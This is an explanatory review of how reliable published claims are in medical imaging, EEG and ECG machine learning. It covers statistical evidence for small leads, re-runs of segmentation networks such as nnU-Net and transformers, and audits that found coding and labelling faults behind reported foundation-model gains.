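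The 86% is therefore probably somewhat too high, though it's hard to know by how much without the accuracies in the 43 papers. The problem matters less for the typical lead of one point. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94, the probability is 0.25 under their assumption and still 0.11 if the models share failures on 4% of the images.

The 5% threshold is a convention, and a stricter or looser one would change the share of papers above it. But 58% of the classification papers were above 30%, where the evidence is weak by any standard.

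The phrase "false claim" is easy to misread, because the study shows that most of the papers it examined lacked good evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong. In the worked example, the leader still has a 71% probability of being the better method. If the calculation's assumptions held, around 71 of a hundred papers with results like these would have ranked the two methods correctly.

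The result also depends on the starting assumption that the new method and its rival are equally likely to be better. If new methods usually help a little, the true probabilities that the new method isn't better are lower. They are higher if researchers tried many versions and published the luckiest, or tuned their own method more carefully. The result is numerically similar to a p-value here, but it isn't one. A p-value is the probability of seeing so large a lead if the new method were no better, and doesn't directly measure how likely the new method is to be better.

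### Adding training luck to the calculation

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, broadly reproduced the calculation but argue that it is too lenient because it ignores chance variation between training runs. They collected estimates of this variation from Bosma and colleagues and one other study, chose a standard deviation of 0.01 as typical, and added it to the uncertainty of each method.

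A larger test set reduces the effect of chance in the choice of patients, but not in the choice of random seed. By the segmentation formula, a claim based on a lead of 0.01 in Dice score would still have a 24% probability of being false with an unlimited number of test scans, and only leads above about 0.023 could bring that probability below 5%. Test sets of realistic size require leads far larger than most published ones. Sanchez and colleagues put the requirement at over 0.04 in Dice score for fewer than 100 scans, and at 6 points of accuracy for fewer than 300 images.

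They warn that their figures may be too pessimistic for large test sets. Two training runs may get different patients right and still be equally good overall, in which case their scores differ mainly because the test set is small. The standard deviation of 0.01 comes from test sets of at most a few hundred cases, so it probably includes some luck in the choice of patients, which the calculation counts twice. Researchers can also shrink the added term by training each method several times and comparing the averages; ten runs each reduce it by a factor of about three. The calculation is therefore a fair warning about papers that train each method once, but it doesn't prove that small improvements are undetectable.

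### Significant gains that are too small to matter

More significance tests would help, but they wouldn't show which improvements are big enough to matter. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) compares a new method with its strongest competitor in four settings. All four gains are statistically significant. The largest, 1.46 points of Dice, may matter, but the other three are only 0.07, 0.11 and 0.14 points. A doctor would probably not notice differences that small, and retraining alone can produce larger ones. When Bosma and colleagues retrained the same method, its Dice score moved by 0.2 points in the steadier task and by 1.9 in the other.

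Leads this small can also depend on how researchers average the scores. In *MedSegBenchmarker*, Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested 11 network designs on three datasets at two image resolutions. They calculated the Dice score in several ways from the same predictions, for example by pooling all the pixels or by averaging over images. In three of the six combinations of dataset and resolution, which design came first depended on the averaging method. Pooling gives large structures more weight, so the choice between pooling and averaging over images should depend on what doctors need.

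### Reporting since 2023

Both surveys cover the 2023 conference, and practice might have improved since. The best later evidence comes from surgical AI, where Reinke and colleagues compared 46 papers from MICCAI 2023 with 89 from MICCAI 2025. They found no general trend towards better validation. One paper in each year reported confidence intervals, and among papers on surgical video, the median test set shrank from 22 videos to 10. The 2025 check was simplified, however, and surgery is a small part of the field, so other areas may have done better.

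Some authors hold themselves to a stricter standard. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), which classifies photographs of the retina, set a rule in advance for its main comparison. A new way of combining three networks would count as an improvement over an equal vote only if it was more accurate in all three training runs and its average gain exceeded the normal variation between runs, 0.0045 in accuracy. The two new combinations had average accuracies of 0.9075 and 0.9116 on 656 test images, against 0.9126 for the equal vote, and the paper reported that neither met the rule. Three runs are few for estimating the variation, but the rule required only two extra rounds of training.

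## What happened when segmentation methods were re-run

A significance test can show that a new method scored higher than its baseline, but not whether the two were set up with equal care. If careful setup alone raises Dice by four points, a well-tuned new network will beat a poorly tuned U-Net by four points even if its design contributes nothing. To find out whether the design helps, somebody has to train both methods again with comparable care.

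Setting up a U-Net involves many decisions. A 3D scan rarely fits into a graphics processor's memory, so the network learns from smaller blocks called patches, and the developer has to choose their size. Scanners also produce voxels of different sizes, so the developer has to choose a common voxel size and convert every scan to it. nnU-Net makes these choices automatically. Kutlusan and Li (2026) explain in *Medical Image Segmentation* that it uses a summary of the dataset to set the network's layout, patch size, voxel size, training schedule and batch size (the number of patches per training step). It also alters the training images at random to add variety. *Lightweight image segmentation for echocardiography* (2025) switched off these alterations and found that most of nnU-Net's scores on heart ultrasound became significantly worse.

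### Nineteen configurations on six datasets

For *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee and colleagues trained 19 configurations of recent segmentation networks. Some were convolutional networks like U-Net, which analyse a scan by combining information from neighbouring voxels. Others were transformers, which can relate any part of a patch to any other part. Mamba networks are also designed to capture long-range connections, but with less computation, by processing the image as a sequence. Developers of transformer and Mamba networks had claimed better results than U-Net.

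Every configuration used the same five folds of each dataset and had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Isensee and colleagues used a method's automatic configuration if it had one, otherwise its published settings for the most similar dataset, and otherwise its defaults. If training failed to converge, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

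The table shows average Dice scores in percent for ten of the configurations, with the number of scans under each dataset's name. The last column gives the approximate time for one training run.

| Network | Type | BTCV (30) | ACDC (200) | LiTS (131) | BraTS (1,251) | KiTS (489) | AMOS (360) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
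| nnU-Net ResEnc XL | Convolutional | 83.28 | 91.48 | 81.19 | 91.18 | 88.67 | 89.68 | 66 |
| MedNeXt L (k3) | Convolutional | 84.70 | 92.65 | 82.14 | 91.35 | 88.25 | 89.62 | 68 |
| CoTr | Transformer | 81.95 | 90.56 | 79.10 | 90.73 | 84.59 | 88.02 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.89 | 91.29 | 76.50 | 90.68 | 81.27 | 83.81 | 15 |
| SwinUNETRV2 | Transformer | 80.85 | 92.01 | 77.85 | 90.74 | 84.14 | 86.24 | 15 |
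| nnFormer | Transformer | 80.86 | 92.40 | 77.40 | 90.22 | 75.85 | 81.55 | 8 |
| U-Mamba, bottleneck | Mamba | 83.51 | 91.79 | 80.40 | 91.26 | 86.22 | 89.13 | 24 |
| U-Mamba, encoder | Mamba | 82.41 | 91.22 | 80.27 | 90.91 | 86.34 | 88.38 | 47 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba | Convolutional | 83.69 | 91.89 | 80.57 | 91.26 | 85.98 | 89.04 | 24 |

On KiTS, a collection of kidney tumour scans, SwinUNETR scored almost five points below the original nnU-Net from 2018, and nnFormer scored ten points below it. Isensee and colleagues conclude that the transformers failed to match nnU-Net. The one exception in their table is the heart dataset ACDC, where SwinUNETRV2 and nnFormer both scored higher than the original nnU-Net.

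Setup also had a large effect on scores in the same experiment. Isensee and colleagues ran SwinUNETR in both nnU-Net and Auto3DSeg, a competing program that configures networks automatically. On KiTS, it scored 81.27 in nnU-Net and 52.82 in Auto3DSeg. This 28-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst networks run in nnU-Net.

### U-Mamba with the Mamba layers switched off

U-Mamba adds Mamba layers to a U-Net with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. Its developers had not tested the same network without the Mamba layers, so Isensee and colleagues did, and found that the scores hardly changed. Adding Mamba layers only to the bottleneck, the deepest part of the network, changed the score by at most 0.24 points on any of the six datasets. Adding them throughout the encoder, the half that analyses the image, doubled the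 training time and lowered the score on five of the six. Isensee and colleagues therefore attribute U-Mamba's published gains to the residual U-Net.

This is the most convincing result in the paper because it doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned a competing method. The networks differ only in the Mamba layers, which were supposed to bring the improvement. Mamba layers could still help in some other design.

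### Datasets that separate methods poorly

Isensee and colleagues also measured how well each dataset distinguishes good methods from bad ones:

suitability = (standard deviation of the average scores of different methods) / (standard deviation of one method's scores across the five folds, averaged over methods)

BTCV, a set of abdominal scans, has only 30 cases, so each fold tests six. A typical method's score varied by 2.39 points from fold to fold, slightly more than the 2.24 points by which the methods differed from each other (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.94). BraTS, a brain tumour dataset, has plenty of cases but little room for improvement. All 16 configurations inside nnU-Net scored between 90.2 and 91.5.

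The ratio depends on which methods are in the comparison. Two of the three networks in Auto3DSeg did very badly on some datasets, which made the methods look further apart. Isensee and colleagues give the ratios with and without the three:

| Dataset | All methods | Without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 4.74 | 4.77 |
| KiTS | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| ACDC | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| LiTS | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS | 1.27 | 0.53 |
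| BTCV | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Isensee and colleagues recommend AMOS, KiTS and ACDC, but the case for ACDC depends largely on two weak networks. The ratio is also a rather strict measure, because all methods are tested on the same folds, and a method that scores a point higher than another in all five may well be better, even on BTCV. A low ratio is still a good reason to distrust a small lead. The recent papers they examined used a median of three datasets, and in eight of the papers they cite, BTCV or BraTS made up at least half of the test.

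### Objections to the 2024 comparison

The results may be biased because the developers of nnU-Net ran the comparison, and ran 16 of the 19 configurations inside their own framework. Isensee and colleagues point out that the developers of the competing methods in that group had already built them in nnU-Net, except for SwinUNETR. Convolutional networks also did well outside nnU-Net. In Auto3DSeg, the convolutional SegResNet beat SwinUNETR on all six datasets, even though SwinUNETR started with pretrained weights.

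Limited tuning of the competitors is a more serious problem. Isensee and colleagues retried SegResNet on one fold of KiTS with longer training, larger patches and eight graphics processors. Its score rose from 83.73 with default settings to 87.77, above the original nnU-Net's 86.25. This took about 247 processor-hours, while a small residual version of nnU-Net reached 87.91 in 11. They made no comparable second attempt with the transformers. They would rather have developers supply instructions for new datasets than tune other people's methods by hand. That is reasonable, but the table therefore shows what the transformers achieve with their available settings rather than the best they could do.

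MedNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets. Several researchers who worked on *nnU-Net Revisited* had also helped to develop MedNeXt. It took over seven times as long to train as the original nnU-Net, and the largest residual nnU-Net, with a training time similar to MedNeXt's, beat it on KiTS. Part of MedNeXt's lead came from converting scans to voxels of 1 mm on each side. When Isensee and colleagues made the same change to a residual nnU-Net and adjusted the patch size to suit, MedNeXt's lead shrank from 0.96 to 0.01 points on ACDC and from 1.35 to 0.69 on BTCV.

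One of the conference's reviewers recommended rejection because the message wasn't new, and another because the paper proposed no original method and included no datasets of thin, branching structures such as blood vessels. Isensee and colleagues replied that the demand for a new method was an example of the bias they were describing. A third reviewer strongly supported the paper but suspected that convolutional networks had won because the datasets were small and nearly all the networks had been trained from scratch. Transformers often do best after pretraining on a large collection of other images.

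The published paper acknowledges this limit. In a side experiment, pretraining on a large CT collection raised the KiTS score of STU-Net, a scaled-up U-Net, from 85.84 to 88.32, which suggests that the limit matters. STU-Net is convolutional, so pretraining can help more than just transformers.

### Transformers catch up with nnU-Net

A year later, much of the same group trained nine influential transformer networks alongside nnU-Net in *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025). nnU-Net outperformed all nine on a kidney dataset and eight of them on abdominal organs. Most of these networks also contain many convolutional layers, so Wald and colleagues tested versions without the transformer blocks. Six of the nine lost less than 3% of their performance, and some improved. The three that clearly depended on their transformer blocks were among the weakest.

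More data did not change the result much. Wald and colleagues trained each network on between 1% and 100% of 1,000 scans, and only one, CoTr, overtook the U-Net. The experiment partly addresses the objection about small datasets, but it did not cover pretraining.

They then designed a transformer, PrimusV2. A medium-sized version averaged 81.43 across nine datasets, compared with 80.73 for the original nnU-Net, 81.48 for a large residual nnU-Net and 81.72 for MedNeXt. Removing the transformer blocks lowered the score by about five points in their development tests, so the blocks did contribute in this model.

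PrimusV2's lead over the original nnU-Net comes almost entirely from the four datasets that Wald and colleagues used to develop it. It averaged 1.6 points higher on those four, but on the five datasets they had kept aside, the averages were 76.28 and 76.27, although PrimusV2 scored higher on three of the five. The results are good evidence that a transformer can now match the original nnU-Net on new datasets without pretraining, but weaker evidence that it does better.

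The development of Primus also shows why it matters how competing methods are tuned. An early version of the largest Primus network scored 67.47 on liver tumours with one learning rate and 81.81 with a rate ten times lower. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (Torrejón, Hernández and Sánchez, 2026) compares five brain-tumour networks under identical training settings, so that any difference in scores should come from the design. This stops researchers from favouring their own method, but the same settings can suit some networks much better than others.

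Convolutional networks also came out ahead in other comparisons, including the Touchstone benchmark, which Wald and colleagues cite. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), SegResNet beat three transformers, though it only slightly outperformed the best one, UNETR++.

### Larger gains on images from other sources

Newer networks look better against the ordinary U-Net when the test images come from collections not used in training. Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 100 variants of U-Net in *U-Bench*, using 28 collections of 2D images, including ultrasound, skin photographs and X-rays. They trained the networks on 20 of the collections and kept the other eight for testing only. On held-out images from the training collections, more than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant improvement over the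 ordinary U-Net, which ranked 25th on average score. On the eight unseen collections, the ordinary U-Net ranked 72nd.

Some of those variants may still be better, but the gains on familiar data were small. The best variant of each year improved the overlap score by only 1 to 2% on average over the decade, compared with more than 3% on unseen collections.

Tang and colleagues suggest that newer networks transfer better because they can relate distant parts of an image. Pretraining is another possible reason. The team used each variant's official settings, including any pretrained weights, so some variants had been trained on far more images than the U-Net.

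Kutlusan and Li adapted DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on 142 million ordinary photographs and other natural images, to outline bowel polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They compared it with two U-Nets that followed nnU-Net's recipe and were trained from scratch. With the full training data, DINOv2 was no more accurate than the U-Nets on held-out images from the same source, and it missed small lesions more often. But it had a higher Dice score than the U-Nets on all eight external test sets.

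Those eight sets are not fully independent. One consists of images that also appear in another, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training images. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of DINOv2's transformer design. Still, it supports the reviewer's suspicion about training from scratch, and it shows that models that tie on one hospital's images can differ on another's.

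### Methods that worked only on heart scans

Outlining every structure in a 3D scan takes experts a long time, so some researchers train networks on rough scribbles instead. They had tested these methods almost entirely on two sets of heart MRI scans. In *Revisiting 3D Medical Scribble Supervision*, Gotkowski, Maier-Hein and Isensee re-ran four of the methods on seven datasets, five of which showed other organs or tumours. They called the collection ScribbleBench and generated its scribbles automatically from the full expert outlines.

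| Method | Two heart datasets, expert scribbles | Seven datasets, generated scribbles |
|---|---|---|
| ShapePU | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| ScribFormer | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| CycleMix | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| DMSPS | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| nnU-Net, scored only on scribbled voxels in training | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On heart scans, nnU-Net's average Dice score was in the middle of the group, so those results alone would have given no reason to choose it. Across the seven datasets, its average Dice score was 0.11 higher than that of the best specialised method and only 0.04 lower than that of an nnU-Net trained on complete outlines.

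The generated scribbles explain some of ShapePU's collapse, because its score also fell sharply on one of the heart datasets when generated scribbles replaced the experts' scribbles. The other three methods did about as well on the heart scans with either kind, so the change of organ is the more likely cause of their lower scores. Gotkowski and colleagues also removed the special techniques that the four methods' developers had added. These techniques had raised scores on heart scans by up to 0.43, but on the wider collection they gave no benefit and in most cases lowered scores. Isensee is also an author of this paper, so the winning baseline again comes from the group that ran the test.

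### Reproducing a score without confirming the lead

Some published results can be reproduced. In *MNet++*, Odendaal and Bajic (2026) reimplemented MNet, a network for scans with widely spaced slices, using the settings in its developers' code. Their version scored 89.0 on prostate scans, close to the published 89.8. On liver tumours it scored only 54.6, against a published 66.3, but they had trained it on 50 scans instead of 131 and for less than a third as long. The developers' own code scored 52.1 under the same conditions, so the shortfall is weak evidence against the published liver score.

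Odendaal and Bajic had decided to count a reproduction as successful if its score was within two or three points of the published one. But MNet's published lead over nnU-Net on prostate scans was only 0.3 points, 89.8 to 89.5, and they did not re-run nnU-Net. They confirmed that MNet works about as well as its developers reported, but not that it beats nnU-Net.

*Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) tested both kinds of claim by rebuilding a method that finds blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks on microscope slides. The method learns what clean tissue looks like and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. Its original authors had added a training step that pushes clean and damaged areas further apart in the model's internal representation. No code was available, so Moutselos and Maglogiannis trained several versions where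 the description was ambiguous.

The added step raised the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.688, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.034. A second training run gave a gain of 0.019. The improvement came from catching pen marks, not the folds and air bubbles the step was meant to catch.

The method's lead over GrandQC, an existing program, did not reappear. The original paper reported 0.784 for the new method and 0.762 for GrandQC. In the rebuilt comparison, GrandQC scored 0.755 and the new method 0.688, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was better. Only 24 slides were available for testing, and four of them contained 70% of the damaged area that counted towards the score. The result also depended on whether GrandQC's category for dark spots and foreign objects counted as damage. Without that category, GrandQC's score fell to 0.691, almost level with the rebuilt method.

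The rebuilt method may also be weaker than the original. It found 53% of the pen-marked area, compared with a published 87%. The original authors reported training on 63,000 clean image patches, but Moutselos and Maglogiannis could extract only 2,185, because the description left out how densely to sample the slides and how much tissue a patch had to contain. They could not test whether having fewer patches caused the gap.

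## What happened when EEG and ECG results were re-run

Research on EEG and ECG increasingly uses pretrained foundation models such as REVE. Their developers usually claim that the pretraining, or a new way of adapting a pretrained model, raises scores. Several groups retested such claims in 2025 and 2026. In the most detailed test, published gains of 36 and 30 points disappeared.

### How a linear probe compares models

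A foundation model contains an encoder, which turns a stretch of recording into a list of numbers called features. Two EEG models, CBraMod and BIOT, were trained to do this without labels from doctors. CBraMod was trained to fill in hidden pieces of the signal, and BIOT to match recordings to altered copies of themselves.

To find out what the features contain, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Only these weights depend on the labelled cases. Fine-tuning instead retrains the whole model for each task. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, prefer probes for comparing models because each model needs different fine-tuning settings, and finding them can take a lot of computing.

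A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find. In *NeuroAtlas*, Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) found that frozen foundation models with linear probes classified sleep stages less well than specialised sleep models that read many 30-second stretches in order. Replacing the linear probe with a small network that does the same closed most of the gap.

### Seizure-detection gains that disappeared

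Dani and Liebe (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, proposed a way to adapt a foundation model to a new hospital's recordings with little computation. The method repeats the pretraining task on unlabelled recordings from the new dataset but updates only the encoder's last block, about 9% of the model's parameters. A linear probe then learns the target task as usual.

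The test used CHB-MIT, a public collection of EEG recordings from people with epilepsy. Adaptation raised ROC-AUC (multiplied by 100) from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod. Before adaptation, both pretrained models had scored close to chance (50), which was a warning sign.

In November 2026, two independent researchers, Johny and Sankoorikal, published an audit of these results titled *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*. They ran the released code and also wrote their own version. The documented commands crashed until the researchers supplied a missing setting. After that, the two versions agreed almost exactly when they started from the same weights and data. The researchers found two faults in the released code.

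One fault was that the adaptation step loads the pretrained weights only if the user fills in a setting that is empty by default and that none of the configuration files or instructions mention. Otherwise it creates an encoder with random weights, adapts its last block, and overwrites the pretrained encoder with the result. The baseline still uses the pretrained encoder, so the default code compares a pretrained model with a mostly random one instead of the same model before and after adaptation.

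On the people in this test set, a probe on random BIOT weights scored 90.1, compared with 55.0 for a probe on the pretrained weights. The apparent benefit of adapting the model came from discarding its pretraining.

The other fault affected CBraMod's probe. CBraMod ends in a layer that turns features back into an EEG signal for the filling-in exercise. Its developers remove this layer before they train a seizure classifier, but the released code leaves it in, so the probe receives the reconstructed signal instead of the features. The code also leaves on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the frozen encoder gives different output each time it processes the same recording.

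Johny and Sankoorikal corrected these settings separately and together, always starting from the pretrained weights:

| What CBraMod's probe reads | Dropout | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed signal | On | 65.4 | 74.0 | +8.67 |
| Reconstructed signal | Off | 83.3 | 85.4 | +2.06 |
| Features | On | 87.1 | 87.5 | +0.40 |
| Features | Off | 92.0 | 92.0 | +0.01 |

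With both settings corrected, CBraMod scored 92.0 without adaptation, above the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe had published for the adapted model. BIOT's corrected gain was −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.8 to +2.6), and the interval for CBraMod's gain was −0.02 to +0.04. These intervals cover variation between five random seeds on the same test patients, so they don't show how the gains would vary with other patients.

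### Whether the faults explain the published numbers

Released code may differ from the code that produced a paper's results, and Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings Dani and Liebe had used. For BIOT, there is strong circumstantial evidence that the published gain came from comparing a randomly initialised, adapted model with the frozen pretrained one. When the audit made that comparison, the gain was 36.0 points, close to the published 36.2, although both models scored about five points higher than published.

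In a separate experiment, Dani and Liebe adapted BIOT's last block, its last two blocks or all of its blocks, and reported scores of 88.7, 88.4 and 88.6 respectively. With random starting weights, the audit got 88.5 in all three cases. With pretrained weights, the released code gave 52.5, 63.5 and 87.4. The published scores hardly change with the number of blocks adapted, so they too fit a random start much better than a pretrained one.

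The evidence for CBraMod is weaker, because no configuration in the audit reproduced its published baseline of 54.1. With the default settings, which use a larger classifier than a linear probe, the baseline was 84.2. No single configuration reproduced all four published scores. Dani and Liebe do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

Johny and Sankoorikal also checked that their copy of BIOT's pretrained weights worked. They fine-tuned the model on labelled seizures and got a ROC-AUC of 0.8753, compared with the 0.8752 that BIOT's developers had reported. They could not check the results for the two other EEG collections in Dani and Liebe's paper because they did not have access to the data, but the same faulty code handles those collections.

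### Random weights, noise and better-trained probes

Even a correctly coded adaptation can raise a score for reasons unrelated to brain signals. Johny and Sankoorikal used two controls to detect this. They ran a probe on a random, unadapted encoder to see what score is possible without pretraining. They also adapted the pretrained model to random noise with the same average and spread as the EEG in each channel. If noise raises the score as much as real EEG does, the increase is not evidence that the model learned anything useful from the EEG.

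Both controls were also run on a broader set of tests. The people in CHB-MIT were divided into five groups and each group was tested in turn, as were the people in Siena, a collection covering 14 people and 47 seizures. Adapting the last block of a random encoder changed its score by at most 1.1 points on average in any of these settings. Adapting the pretrained CBraMod raised its score by at most 0.3 points. BIOT seemed to benefit more, gaining 9.2 points on Siena, but adapting it to noise produced 7.6 of those points.

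Noise could help because the probes were poorly trained. Features differ in how quickly a probe can learn from them. The numbers in random BIOT features, for example, are 3.5 to 11 times larger than those in pretrained ones. With only ten passes through the data, a probe may therefore score higher on one set of features even if both contain the same information.

Johny and Sankoorikal then gave every version of the models the same careful probe training, trying 30 combinations of settings, allowing up to 500 passes through the data, and using the validation participants to choose the settings and stopping point. The unadapted BIOT's score on Siena rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from adaptation shrank from 9.2 to 1.7 points. Two stronger versions of the adaptation, which had gained more than 21 points on Siena with the original probe training, gained 2.4 and 3.1 points with the better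 training.

The audit used these better-trained probes to make 18 comparisons between adapted and unadapted models, across different datasets, ways of scaling the data and versions of the features. The differences ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Johny and Sankoorikal treated an effect as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within three points of zero. After they allowed for overlap between the training sets of the five test groups, 12 of the 18 comparisons met this standard.

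The other six effects remain unresolved. The largest gain, 5.7 points for BIOT, had a 95% interval from −1.0 to +12.3, so adaptation may have helped considerably or not at all. The number of effects that count as negligible depends on the chosen margin of three points, and with a margin of one point only two of the 18 do. Johny and Sankoorikal also chose several of their checks after seeing earlier results, although they wrote down the procedure for each before running it. The audit is strong evidence against gains of 30 points on CHB-MIT, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit from adaptation.

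### A seizure test that at least 14 papers share

The random encoder did so well because of which patients were in the test set. Dani and Liebe had prepared CHB-MIT using a method from BIOT's developers that tests on only two of the 24 cases. Pretrained BIOT features scored 41.2 on one of these patients and 64.0 on the other, while random features scored 97.0 and 86.1. Across the five groups in the audit's broader test, the average advantage of random features fell from 35.1 points to 2.0, with an interval from −13.1 to +17.0.

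The labels are also odd. The protocol cuts each recording into 10-second windows and labels a window as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it. Suppose a seizure lasts from second 5 to second 45. The windows from 0 to 10 and from 40 to 50 count as seizures, but the three windows between them count as normal, even though the seizure continues throughout. In the test set, this rule labels 70 of the 114 windows that contain seizure activity (61%) as normal. The rule would make more sense for the different task of detecting when seizures begin and end.

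The protocol then adds extra windows around each seizure, starting every five seconds, and labels all of them as seizures. In the example, the extra window from second 14 to second 24 is labeled a seizure, although the two ordinary windows that together cover it are labeled normal. These extra windows make up 206 of the 252 seizure windows in the test set, or 82%. A model can therefore get credit many times for detecting one long seizure.

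The label problems did not cause the randomly initialised BIOT's advantage. It still led by 30.9 points when Johny and Sankoorikal trained the probe with corrected labels and kept the same two test patients. The effects of the rule and the extra windows also partly cancel out, so correcting both raised the randomly initialised BIOT's area under the precision-recall curve only from 36.9 to 37.4.

Neither test patient appears in the training data, so none of this is the usual leakage caused by having the same person in both sets. The validation set does have that leakage, because one of its two cases is a second recording period from a person in the training set. Developers therefore choose when to stop training based partly on results from someone whose data the model was trained on.

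To find out how far the protocol had spread, Johny and Sankoorikal listed 524 papers that cite BIOT or CBraMod. They searched the full text of the 355 that were freely available, along with journal databases and code repositories, and confirmed that 14 papers use the protocol, including the papers that introduced BIOT and CBraMod and the one by Dani and Liebe. Several of the 14 appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. They confirmed eight from code and six only from the paper's text, which seldom shows which label rule a group used. Five more papers probably use the protocol.

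Someone who reads only the papers could easily miss these problems. Some papers describe the windows as non-overlapping, which is true only before the protocol adds extra windows. The BIOT paper describes a different patient split from the one in its code.

Every group that adopts the shared protocol uses the same two patients, and a ranking based on those two may change with two others. The protocol does make these papers easier to compare with each other than the retinal papers that counted different pixels. Johny and Sankoorikal don't claim that the scores in these papers are wrong, and the census doesn't show that they are.

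### An ECG labelling mistake that lowered scores

Inherited mistakes can also make models look worse than they are. Lewis and colleagues found an example in PTB-XL, a collection of 21,799 ECGs that many groups use to compare foundation models. In one of its tasks, models have to recognise specific heart conditions. Researchers store the correct answers in a table with one column for each condition, and most groups had used the same files and code.

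In these files, three columns were in a different order in the training table than in the validation and test tables. They held the labels for atrioventricular block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), enlargement of the right atrium, and a type of ischaemia (poor blood supply). The code found each column by its position instead of its name, so a probe could learn to recognise one condition and lose points because the test compared its answers with the labels for another.

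Lewis and colleagues corrected this mistake and re-ran several published models, including MERL, D-BETA and MELP. The table compares the developers' published scores with the new ones, as ROC-AUC multiplied by 100. The last two columns show a task with broader diagnoses, which the mistake did not affect.

| Model | Specific conditions, published | Specific conditions, re-run | Broad diagnoses, published | Broad diagnoses, re-run |
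|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 84.7 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| D-BETA | 85.2 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| MELP | 87.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 | 90.3 |

Scores on the affected task rose by 5 to 7 points. On the broader task, changes ranged from −0.3 to +2.4 points, so ordinary differences between runs probably explain only a small part of the rise on the affected task. MERL was slightly behind D-BETA in the published results but almost two points ahead in the re-run.

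Authors who copy scores can now make misleading comparisons. A model tested with the corrected columns could appear about five points better than an equally good older model whose score came from the original files.

### EEG foundation models against simpler methods

Finding out whether foundation models are generally better than simpler methods requires testing many models on many datasets, which an audit of one paper can't do. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three EEG foundation models (BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM) on 11 tasks from 14 public datasets and compared them with two older kinds of classifier, which used measurements such as the strength of different brain rhythms. The people in the training and test sets were always different.

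A foundation model had the highest balanced accuracy on seven of the 11 tasks and an older classifier on four. For the seven tasks in which a model classifies a whole recording, the results were:

| Task | Recordings in the test | Best older classifier | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | 276 | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Epilepsy | 389 | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's disease | 153 | 0.658 | 0.687 |
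| Parkinson's disease, new dataset | 39 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 11 | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 28 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 13 | 0.679 | 0.545 |

The foundation models' clearest wins came in the two largest tests, but from different models. LaBraM was best at recognising abnormal recordings, while BENDR came first on epilepsy, where LaBraM scored only 0.565. The smallest tests show very little. The test for obsessive-compulsive disorder had only 11 recordings, so one more correct answer changes balanced accuracy by at least 0.08, and LaBraM's lead of 0.023 is too small to mean anything.

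The older classifiers had their largest lead on sleep stages, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.19 for the best foundation model. Guessing among the six categories would give 0.17. The comparison may have been unfair, because BENDR and Neuro-GPT had not been pretrained on any of the electrode positions in that dataset, and Kastrati and colleagues had to assign its channels to arbitrary inputs.

Kontras and colleagues got a very different result on sleep with a much larger benchmark of 42 datasets, about 260,000 hours of EEG and 20 models. They trained linear probes on frozen encoders and prepared the recordings as each model's pretraining required. Foundation models classified sleep stages about as well as specialised models that were also limited to one 30-second stretch at a time. The failure in EEG-Bench was therefore probably due more to its electrodes and data preparation than to a general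 weakness of foundation models.

NeuroAtlas is less favourable to pretrained models on seizures. Kontras and colleagues measured how many seizures each model found at different rates of false alarms, and summarised this in a score from 0 to 1. CBraMod with random weights averaged 0.44 across seven datasets. Most pretrained models scored within about 0.05 of that, and only NeuroLM and REVE were clearly better, at 0.55 each. When the probe was trained on other seizure datasets instead of the one it was tested on, every model lost between a quarter and almost half of its score.

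Kontras and colleagues randomised only CBraMod, so for other models the comparison with the random baseline mixes the effect of pretraining with differences in network design. They suggest that future work compare each model with a randomised version of itself, as the audit did for BIOT and CBraMod.

The EEG models in NeuroAtlas did not consistently beat foundation models trained on general time series that included no EEG. The most reliable method for estimating a person's age from sleep EEG was an older one, built for that purpose from hand-designed measurements. Most EEG models recognised imagined movements better than chance at first, but their scores were no longer statistically significant after Kontras and colleagues filtered the recordings and removed the first second after each cue, when eye movements are common.

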